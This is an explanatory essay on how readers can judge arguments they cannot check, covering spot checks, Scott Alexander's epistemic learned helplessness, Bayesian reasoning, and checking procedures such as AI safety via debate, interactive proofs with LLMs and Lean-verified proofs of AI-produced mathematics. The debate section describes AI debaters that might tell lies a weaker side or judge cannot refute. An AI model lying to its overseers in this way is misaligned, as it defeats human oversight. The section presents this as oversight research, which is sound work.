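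The novelist Michael Crichton thought people often fail to draw this inference. In his speech *Why Speculate* (2002), he described someone who reads a newspaper article about a subject they know well and finds that the journalist has reversed cause and effect. The reader then turns the page and believes the report on foreign affairs. Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. He contrasted it with the legal maxim that a witness who is untruthful in one part is untruthful in all.

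Crichton offered no data, and said at the start of the speech that he would make assertions without factual support. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* cites a writer who found that press headlines about their own fields were mostly accurate. It suggests that the idea may be popular because people enjoy finding journalists' mistakes. The inference is also weaker for newspapers than for essays, because the journalist who got the physics wrong probably didn't write the foreign news, whereas the same author wrote all five steps of the example essay.

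Under some simple assumptions, it is possible to calculate how much a spot check should reassure the reader. Suppose the author gets each step right with probability p, which is the same for every step, and that given p, getting one step right has no effect on the others. The reader doesn't know p, and begins with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An author with a given p passes three checks out of three with probability p³, so passing makes high values of p more likely. Rescaled so that the total probability is 1, the reader's new distribution for p is 4p³. From this:

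Expected rate of correct steps = ∫ p × 4p³ dp = 4/5

Chance that two further steps are both right = ∫ p² × 4p³ dp = 4/6 = 2/3

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The second answer is slightly higher than 4/5 × 4/5, which is 64%, because the two steps share the same unknown p. If one of them turned out to be right, that would be a reason to expect more of the other. The same method gives these results for other spot checks:

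| Checks passed | Expected rate of correct steps | Chance that two further steps are both right |
|---|---|---|
| None made | 50% | 33% |
| 2 out of 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 out of 3 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 out of 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 out of 10 | 92% | 85% |

Three successful checks double the chance that steps 2 and 3 are both right, from 1/3 to 2/3. A single failure would lower it to 40%, a serious drop but a much smaller one than the legal maxim implies. The reader of the essay should perhaps use the row for two checks, because step 5 is a judgment about what regulators should do, and getting it right is weak evidence that the author handles facts carefully.

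### When the unchecked steps are different

The calculation treats the author's steps as equally hard to get right. But the reader chose the steps that were easy to check, and the author could have looked up the same dates the reader did. Authors may also correct mistakes in these steps after other readers point them out. An author who wanted to hide a weak claim would put it where few people could test it.

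Suppose that the author has one rate for checkable steps and an independent rate for technical ones, each with a uniform prior. Passing three easy checks then gives no information about the technical steps, and the chance that steps 2 and 3 are both right stays at 1/3. If the reader thinks it equally likely that the author has one rate or two, the chance is 50%, halfway between 1/3 and the 2/3 that a single rate would give. The successful checks don't help the reader decide between these possibilities, because three passes are equally probable under both.

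The reader's estimate can be much too high if the author is less reliable on technical steps than on easy ones. An author who gets 95% of easy steps right and 50% of technical ones will pass all three checks about 86% of the time. The reader will then calculate a 67% chance that both technical steps are right, when the true chance is only 25%, assuming that errors in one are unrelated to errors in the other. The estimate can also be too low, because a biochemist who wrote the essay might be careless about prices but very reliable on step 2.

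In *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019), Elizabeth says that spot checks assume the checked claims are representative of the whole book. Her own experience shows that some claims are harder to check than others. A quick search confirmed that the emperor Valerian spent his last years as a Persian prisoner. She and three other people also searched for the claim that nobody built ships larger than Roman ones until the 15th century, and it seemed to be true. It was wrong, because Chinese ships had surpassed Roman ones in size about a century before European ships did. She caught the mistake only because she already knew enough about medieval China to look there.

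She also found that a book can pass nearly every check and still leave the main question open. Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* and Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome* both passed almost all of their checks, yet they give very different causes for the fall of the western empire. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book and 6 times in Ward-Perkins's, mostly where he dismisses it as a cause. Checking what each author included would not reveal what he left out. This is a particular problem for step 3, the claim that no other difference between heavy and light consumers explains the disease.

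A better spot check would include at least one technical claim. The reader could ask a biochemist to check a claim the essay makes about digestion, even if it isn't part of the main argument. If the author's accuracy on technical steps is separate from their accuracy on dates and prices, finding one technical claim correct raises the chance that steps 2 and 3 are both right from 1/3 to 1/2, while any number of extra checks on dates and prices would leave it at 1/3. Such checks can take a long time, though. *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* estimates that thoroughly checking a single paragraph of a published paper takes 10 to 20 hours.

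## The case for giving uncheckable arguments little weight

Few readers will spend 10 to 20 hours checking one technical paragraph, so most will finish the example essay with only an impression that it was convincing. On the third view, that impression should count for very little if they couldn't have spotted a mistake. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes the best-known case for this view in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2019.

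### Rival accounts of the ancient world

When he was young, Alexander read pseudohistory books such as Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*. Velikovsky seemed so obviously right that Alexander hardly bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read some, they seemed so strong that he couldn't understand how he had believed the book. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt foolish for having doubted it. This went on for several more rounds.

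Alexander then read other cranks, who variously explained Noah's flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each case seemed practically proven, but they contradicted one another, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now gives him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what historians think, he will agree that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness", adapting the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure.

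He says he has the same trouble in medicine, even though he is a doctor. Outside his specialty, a theory that traces everything to some obscure chemical on a little-known metabolic pathway can seem very convincing to him even when it is badly wrong. Step 2 of the example essay is a claim of roughly that kind.

### What it is worth to find an argument convincing

Alexander's justification is that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then sounding convincing is no evidence, and he should keep the belief he started with. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. Let H be the claim that the additive causes the disease, and C the fact that the reader finds the essay's case for H convincing. The ratio is:

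P(C given H) / P(C given not-H)

Suppose the reader starts out 5% confident that the additive causes the disease, because few additives cause diseases. Suppose also that they have a 90% chance of finding the case convincing if it does and a 60% chance if it doesn't. These numbers are invented. Imagine 1,000 essays like this one, each about a different additive. In 50 of them the additive causes the disease, and the reader finds 45 of those convincing. In the other 950 it doesn't, and the reader finds 570 of those convincing. So 45 of the 615 convincing essays are right, or about 7%.

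The result depends heavily on how often false arguments convince the reader:

| Chance of being convinced if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in H, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 14% |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 49% |

The first row describes Alexander's position on ancient history. He is right not to move at all only if the two chances are exactly equal, which they rarely will be, but in the second row they differ so little that it hardly matters. The last row might describe a specialist, who should be close to even odds after reading the same essay.

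A reader in the second row would learn more from finding the essay unconvincing. That would happen with 5 of the 50 true claims and 380 of the 950 false ones, so the reader's belief would fall from 5% to about 1%. This assumes that the reader judges fairly. People also imagine flaws in arguments they don't want to accept, and if a reader does that often, finding the essay unconvincing is poor evidence too.

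Readers can roughly estimate their own second number by reading several arguments whose conclusions conflict, as Alexander did by accident. If four incompatible theories all convince someone, at least three of the convincing arguments are false. The test is a little unfair, since the best-known crank books are probably more persuasive than most false arguments. Experiments on padding and technical language also give evidence of how easily weak arguments can look strong.

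### Why non-experts miss the flaws

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl reaches a similar result for arguments against something a person already knows. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, calls an argument apparently flawless if someone has spent significant time on it, found every step compelling and failed to find a mistake. Let F be the fact that an argument is apparently flawless, and M the claim that it is misleading, meaning that its conclusion is false. By Bayes' theorem:

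P(M given F) = P(M) × P(F given M) / P(F)

If misleading arguments are as likely to appear flawless as other arguments, P(F given M) equals P(F). The fraction is then 1, and the person should be as sure as before that the argument is misleading.

Fantl thinks non-experts often can't check an argument's weakest steps because they don't know what it leaves out. An essay can teach its reader every fact it uses, but it may leave out the facts that count against it. Someone judging a statistical argument needs to understand its method and know which other methods might overturn the result. Each new kind of evidence in an argument adds to what the reader has to know, and a longer argument has more places for a mistake. A specialist who can't find a flaw should be more impressed by the argument than a novice who can't, because the specialist would probably have noticed one.

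An argument's existence can be evidence even when a reader can't judge the argument. In a case Fantl discusses, a surgeon tells a patient that a bone in their wrist is broken. The patient goes to the company doctor for a second opinion and sees their own X-ray on the desk, with a note that there is no visible fracture. The patient can't read X-rays, but should still become less sure that the bone is broken, because such an X-ray would be surprising if the bone were broken. It would be much weaker evidence if the patient had expected the company doctor to produce something like it whatever the state of the wrist. On controversial questions, people should expect to meet persuasive arguments for both sides. The existence of the example essay would also be unsurprising if a company that sells the substitute had paid for it.

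### Who is left at the end of a long argument

People who hold an unusual belief sometimes point out that nearly everyone who has studied the whole case for it agrees with them. The economist Philip Trammell explains in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* how this agreement can arise even when the case is weak.

People hear a first round of arguments, and those who aren't persuaded leave. Those interested enough to stay raise objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on. Trammell assumes that how compelling an argument seems depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance. The people who reach the later rounds are therefore disproportionately those who happened to be impressed by the earlier ones. If randomly chosen people had to hear every round, most might reject the arguments.

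Suppose that 1,000 people start reading an argument with ten steps, and that at each step 10% of those still reading reject it and leave. After one step 900 remain, after two 810, and after ten:

1,000 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 349

The 349 remaining readers all accept the argument because the other 651, almost two-thirds of the original readers, left after rejecting one of its steps. Those who left disagreed about which step was wrong, and no more than 100 people rejected any one step. Whichever step a critic rejects, 90% of the people who considered it thought it was fine, so the believers can truthfully reply that hardly anyone shares the objection.

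The agreement of the 349 people who finished has a likelihood ratio of 1, because only people who agree reach the end, whether the conclusion is true or false. The number of people who started would be more useful, but outsiders can rarely find it out. If only 2% had left at each step, 817 would have finished, which would be a better sign for the argument.

People don't stop reading at random. A biochemist who sees a mistake in step 2 of the example essay may stop there, and a statistician may stop at step 3. The people who finish could be the ones least able to see what is wrong, so their agreement is only weak evidence for the essay's conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, because people also abandon correct arguments and a small group of believers is sometimes right.

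### Objections

Someone who follows Alexander's policy will ignore new arguments that are correct. In the example with 1,000 essays, dismissing every convincing one would mean missing 45 real dangers, but believing them all would mean also believing 570 false alarms, nearly 13 for each real danger. Alexander accepts the loss, though he is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong and publicize the possibility enough for others to consider it.

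Authors can also help by presenting the opposing case in full, which Fantl recommends partly because it teaches readers enough to judge the argument for themselves. If this cut a reader's chance of being convinced by a false case from 60% to 30%, a convincing essay would raise the reader's belief to 14% instead of 7%.

A harder objection is that the policy leaves the starting belief unspecified. In the spot-check calculation, a reader who knew nothing about the author began with a 1/3 chance that steps 2 and 3 were both right. If that reader also gives H a 1/3 chance, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises it to 43%, while the reader who started at 5% reaches only 7%. When arguments carry so little weight, a reader's final belief depends almost entirely on the starting one. Alexander himself notes that people who grow up in certain circles find it weird to hear that astrology doesn't work. If they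 refused to believe weird things, they would go on believing in astrology.

Some readers start from what happened to similar arguments in the past. Fantl discusses this as the "here-we-go-again" induction. For example, someone might dismiss a new argument for a racist conclusion because earlier ones were eventually discredited. Fantl would like some version of this induction to work but worries that it proves too much. Opponents of abortion use it when they compare arguments for abortion with arguments for slavery. It could also undermine current science, since many past scientific arguments turned out to be misleading. For the additive, the reader could look up how often claims that an additive causes a disease have held up. That would be better than a hunch, although someone still has to decide which past claims are similar enough to count. Alexander's solution for ancient history was to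 adopt the professors' view, but he still has to choose the right experts.

The policy can also become an excuse for laziness or prejudice. Anyone can call an argument too technical to judge, and people are more likely to do so when they dislike its conclusion. Hannon, in *Skepticism, Fallibilism, and Rational Evaluation*, imagines a woman who reads several academic articles and concludes that the death penalty doesn't reduce murder. If she already opposed it on moral grounds, she probably judged the studies that supported her view less strictly, and she won't be able to tell. Hannon cites a large body of psychological research on biases like this and argues that people often can't trust their own evaluation of evidence. Because his concern is bias rather than lack of expertise, it also applies to specialists and to beliefs people held before they read anything.

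Part of the answer is to apply the same discount to arguments whose conclusions the reader welcomes. A reader who already distrusts processed food should be as unmoved by the example essay as a reader who eats it every day. Fantl adds that someone who dismisses an argument for bad reasons may lose their knowledge, even if good reasons for dismissing it were available. Inexperience also does not excuse rejecting step 3 only because of a rival statistical study that the reader understands no better, since they have no grounds for trusting one study over the other.

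Finally, the case for distrusting arguments is itself an argument. Hannon admits that nobody knows his conclusion to be true, but he thinks there may be some justification for it and suggests that people might suspend judgment about it. This is less of a problem for Alexander, because he doesn't distrust all reasoning.

### When to take arguments seriously

Alexander says he usually trusts his own reasoning, but not on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks people with little education should be more cautious, because a politician or a swindler could talk them into almost anything. He claims that taking ideas seriously, which means accepting what an argument implies and acting on it, is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time. He thinks people should learn this skill last, after the skills needed to tell which ideas are correct. The 99% figures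 are rhetorical, since he has no data on how often people go wrong.

Alexander notices that even the cleverest people he knows hold back from acting on some arguments. One is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger's promise of an enormous reward seems to justify paying him, however unlikely he is to keep it. Alexander has never heard a coherent refutation, and has never met anyone who lives by the conclusion. He also speculates that engineers turn up among terrorists because clever people who have never been hurt by believing a bad argument don't learn to distrust ones that sound good. He cites a study of terrorists' education, but it can't show that this is the reason.

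He gives doctors as an example of people who get this right. They ignore most exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, and wait for further studies, meta-analyses and organisations that sift the evidence. But someone else still has to take the new studies seriously enough to test them.

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, describes two situations in which people should think an issue through for themselves. One is a personal decision that no expert has discussed. The other is an issue that isn't very hard but that many experts haven't seriously tried to think through, perhaps because they are biased. Like Lewis, he doesn't think it is enough to show that the experts are biased.

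### Agreement and disagreement with deference

When experts agree, giving uncheckable arguments little weight usually leads to the same belief as deferring to the experts. Huemer's reason resembles Lewis's comparison of a sundial with an atomic clock, in which someone who can use only one instrument should choose the more reliable one. Fantl agrees that someone who can't evaluate climate data should keep believing the scientific consensus after hearing a clever argument against it, because they can still evaluate the experts' testimony. He rejects the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford's stricter view that people who don't have time to study a question shouldn't believe anything about it.

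Lewis would count the reader's own view as one opinion among many, and Huemer would give it even less weight. He thinks that people who try to weigh their own impression against the experts' will overrate it, and that the possible gain is too small to justify the risk. Habryka's objection to Lewis also applies to Huemer, since deciding who the experts are takes some critical thinking.

The two views differ more clearly when there is no trusted source. Defenders of deference mostly discuss what to do when experts have spoken. The sceptical view also covers essays that no expert has examined, and holds that readers should not treat good writing as a substitute for expert judgment. Huemer, like Hardwig and Anderson, recommends suspending judgment when experts are divided, and his reasons would seem to apply when they are silent as well. Alexander's rule is slightly different, because someone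 who thought it 5% likely that the additive causes the disease should keep that estimate, which is closer to disbelief than to suspended judgment.

Neither version requires the reader to forget about the essay. A 7% chance that a common additive causes a serious disease may be too low to justify a ban but high enough to justify asking a biochemist about step 2. In the earlier example, her acceptance of that step had a likelihood ratio of 4, which would make it stronger evidence for the step than the reader's impression of the whole essay was for H.

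## The case for letting opponents and checking procedures test the argument

A biochemist who rejects step 2 of the example essay can point to the mistake, and a reader who would never have found it may then be able to see it. The fourth view therefore advises readers to rely on opponents who have a reason to look for flaws, or on procedures that would probably have exposed them.

For example, in October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Few people could have judged the solutions, but nobody needed number theory to follow the objection from Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems. He replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough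 that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed, and the researchers admitted their mistake.

### Debate

The best-known design for such a contest is in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a way to train AI systems to answer questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI systems receive a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper leaves it to experiments to determine whether that holds in a given setting.

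Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss beaches or temperatures, because each statement answers the one before it. A debater who changes their answer to Hawaii partway through loses. The debate ends when one side has no reply left that could change the judge's mind.

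Narrowing a dispute like this can settle questions far too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 numbers. Bob thinks her total is wrong, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done only 20 additions and one test. Bob can always lead the judge to a false claim about one number if Alice's original total was wrong, but not if it was right.

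Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. A judge who hears from only one side could settle far fewer questions, unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. They call this an analogy, since real debaters and judges are not perfect.

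The judge may not need to know the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until their disagreement is about a single inference. They might both accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, while Alice denies that the free functor is unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that she is wrong. Alice can't switch to another lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they did not claim to know whether people are good at checking inferences full of words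 they don't understand.

### A debate about step 3

Suppose a statistician who works for the additive's manufacturers attacks step 3, the claim that gut damage and no other difference between heavy and light consumers accounts for the extra cases. She says the model can't separate the additive's effect from that of the rest of a processed diet. The author replies that the model adjusts for processed food. She answers that the adjustment relies on asking people whether they eat processed food at least once a week. Nearly everyone said yes, so the model treats someone who eats it every day the same as someone who eats it once a week. The author says she has misread the questionnaire, which asks for the number of meals a week.

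They now disagree about one fact, and the reader can settle it by opening the questionnaire. If it allows only yes-or-no answers, step 3 is unsupported. The statistician doesn't need to find anything else wrong with the essay, because the conclusion depends on every step. Her employer's interests would be a good reason to distrust her if she had given only her opinion, but they don't change what is printed in the questionnaire.

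If the author turns out to be right, the reader has learned less, because the author has answered only one objection and there may be others, such as that the records measure the disease badly. Irving and colleagues argue that a single line of debate is evidence about all the lines nobody pursued, because a strong opponent would have chosen the most damaging one. So if the statistician was careless, or had only an afternoon to read the study, the author's victory doesn't mean much.

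The dispute could also have returned the reader to a statistical question they can't answer. Both sides might agree that the question was yes or no, but the author might maintain that household income, which the model includes, is a good enough substitute for diet. Irving and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty: when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, an opponent can always find a weak piece to attack. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it.

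Debate can fail in other ways. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. The debaters also need to be roughly equal in ability, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker can't refute. And if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, as happened to Alexander when he read Velikovsky and his critics, the debate isn't working. Irving and colleagues point out that this failure is easy to detect by asking judges for their opinion after every statement, and readers can check their own opinions in the same way.

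A known theoretical problem with debate is that an error may be spread so thinly over a long argument that neither side can point to it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) names prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, as a response.

### Interactive proof

A reader may have nobody to argue the other side. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a procedure for this situation called an interactive proof. A powerful party, the prover, makes a claim and answers questions from a weaker party, the verifier, who usually chooses the questions partly at random.

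A common illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. The verifier is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether he swapped them. If the balls differ, she can answer correctly every time. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. After ten correct answers, the verifier still can't see the colours, but he has good evidence that the balls differ. A lecture on colour would have given him much weaker evidence, because she could have given the same lecture about two red balls.

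Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person could check a claim by a large language model (LLM) in this way. In their main example, an LLM has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule has to meet, picks one at random and checks the schedule against the original records. If a speaker named Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, and the organizer picks the requirement that those two sessions not overlap, the claim fails whatever the LLM says.

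For passed checks to justify accepting a claim, Zhang and colleagues require that a false claim have a known minimum chance of failing each check, however cleverly the LLM answers. The person must also carry out each check correctly with at least a known probability, and must be able to do enough checks before running out of time or attention. Let f be the chance that a false claim fails a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes one check with probability 1 − c × f, and passes n checks with probability:

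(1 − c × f)ⁿ

If the organizer is willing to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, this gives the number of checks the claim must pass:

| Chance that a false claim fails a correct check | Chance that the person checks correctly | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 |
| 1 in 20 | 100% | 59 |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 66 |
| None | Any | No number is enough |

The third row would apply to a schedule with 20 requirements, one of which fails. The organizer should check all 20 requirements once, since that is less work than 59 random checks. Random checking saves effort when a false claim would fail in many places, as with the balls.

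Extra checks also make a true claim more likely to fail. If the LLM gives an adequate answer 98% of the time and the person never makes a mistake, a true claim might pass all 59 checks only 30% of the time, compared with 90% for five checks.

Much of what people do when they question a chatbot or an author fits the last row of the table. A reader who asks for a clearer explanation of step 2 gets another paragraph of biochemistry, which they can't check and which might have read much the same if the step were false. Zhang and colleagues allow such questions because they can help a person decide what to check next, but the answers don't count as evidence.

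Step 3 is slightly better suited to this method. A reader with access to the health records could compare randomly chosen entries with the data used in the model, and would probably find any widespread copying errors. Because the reader chooses entries at random, the author can't steer them toward correct ones, as can happen in an ordinary spot check. But this comparison wouldn't reveal that the model leaves out processed food, however many entries the reader checked.

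We don't yet know how reliably people would carry out such checks. Zhang and colleagues used a second LLM as the verifier in their simulations, so the results don't show how often a tired organizer would misread a timetable.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has a stricter procedure, which uses a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language where every definition and inference is explicit. Lean is currently the most widely discussed one. It rejects any inference that doesn't follow from earlier steps, regardless of the author's reputation or how persuasive the prose is. Authors can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but Lean tracks these gaps. When OpenAI published ten new results in a 249-page collection in August 2026, it reported a "sorry" count of zero. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the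 proofs* (2026) explains that this means no step in the formal proofs was left unproven.

Ordinary mathematical prose has no comparable check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Lean guarantees that the formal theorem follows from the definitions and axioms. It doesn't guarantee that the theorem means what the author says it means in English. For example, someone might formalize "the schedule has no conflicts" as "no speaker has two sessions that start at the same time". Lean would accept a proof of this even if Lee had overlapping sessions at 10:00 and 10:15. The reader therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in prose, or trust someone who has. This can still be far less work than checking the proof, since a statement may take up a few lines when its proof takes up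 hundreds of pages.

The reader also has to trust the checking software and look elsewhere to find out whether a result is new. Experts who read OpenAI's ten results complained to Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

A proof assistant would be of limited use for the example essay. It could confirm that the ban follows from the five steps once someone had stated them precisely enough. But it cannot test what the additive does to the gut, so step 2 would remain an assumption.

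### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased AI model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

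OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and some to correct or clarify a statement. Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found them in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

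Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have checked the rest in one day. According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that nobody has formalized, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

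Some manuscripts are hard to test because they are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of the writing was AI slop and that he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, and the response described the result as "a serious hallucination". An outsider can't do much with such a verdict without being told which line of the proof is wrong.

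Mathematicians have examined one result much more closely, a proof by OpenAI's model of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The model produced a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and a second manuscript argued for the still weaker limit of 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof by October 19. Three days later, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. As of October 29, kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann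 Is Not the Riemann* found no completed peer review of both manuscripts.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Within about a day, two organizations that support Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs on an exported copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools also confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, to make sure Alpöge had not proved something subtly different. Understanding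 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs.

If all of these zeros have real part 1/2, none can have a real part above 7/8 or 11/12. Alpöge's proof therefore confirms the conclusions of both OpenAI manuscripts, but it doesn't show that their arguments are sound.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard has noted that no human yet fully understands Alpöge's 17-million-line proof. A non-expert still has better grounds for believing it than for believing some of OpenAI's much shorter manuscripts, or the example essay, which anyone can read in an evening.

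### What the essay would need

The essay has no formal proof and probably never will, so opponents would have to do most of the checking. The lack of objections to step 3 is evidence for it only to the extent that someone has looked for a flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader starts with even odds on the step, that a statistician who examined it would find and publish an existing flaw 80% of the time, and that nobody would raise a false alarm. If the reader knows that a statistician has looked, the silence has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2 = 5, and the probability that step 3 is right rises to 83%. If there is only a 1 in 4 chance that a statistician has looked, the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the probability rises to 56%.

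Manufacturers who stand to lose money from a ban have a strong motive to pay for an examination of the argument behind it. An obscure essay that threatens nobody may never be examined, and the same is true of many of the OpenAI manuscripts. Several mathematicians found some of the manuscripts' questions so specific that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with them.

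The dispute must also narrow to a question the reader can judge. That is plausible for step 3, which a questionnaire might settle, but less so for step 2. The biochemist and the author might narrow their disagreement to whether a particular stain on a slide shows damaged cells, and the reader still couldn't tell who was right. The reader would then have to decide whom to believe, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. Even when the final question is easy, the reader has to look at the questionnaire. In experiments with AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the judge checked the critic's claims.

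## How much doubt each unchecked step adds

Suppose the reader of the example essay has asked around about the biochemistry and the statistics, and now gives its five steps these invented probabilities:

| Step | Probability that it is correct |
|---|---|
| 1. The additive came into use before the disease spread | 95% |
| 2. The body turns it into a compound that damages the gut | 90% |
| 3. That damage, and nothing else, explains the extra cases | 60% |
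| 4. A ban would cost little | 95% |
| 5. Regulators should ban a substance like this | 95% |

Even if each of an argument's five steps is more likely right than wrong, and four of them look very safe, the chance that all five are right may still be below 50%.

Among 100 essays that deserve these same numbers, step 3 is wrong in 40, so all five steps can be right in at most 60. An argument that needs all its steps is never more probable than its weakest step. The number reaches 60 only if every essay with a mistake in another step also has one in step 3. At the other extreme, no essay has more than one mistake, so 5 + 10 + 40 + 5 + 5 = 65 essays fail and 35 are left. The chance that all five steps are right is therefore between 35% and 60%, however the steps depend on one another.

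The lower limit comes from a theorem Patrick Suppes proved in 1966. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs each of them, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal that sum. So nobody can rule out 35% without knowing something about how the steps are related.

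The chain rule of probability makes use of that knowledge:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

If the steps are independent, learning that one is right doesn't change the probability of any other, and the probability that all five are right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 46%. They probably aren't quite independent. As with a spot check, learning that step 2 was right would make step 3 more likely to be right. If that raised step 3 from 60% to 65%, the overall probability would be about 50%. One step being right can also make another less likely. If the compound is so potent that even light consumers suffer damage, the damage is less likely to explain why heavy consumers get the disease more often.

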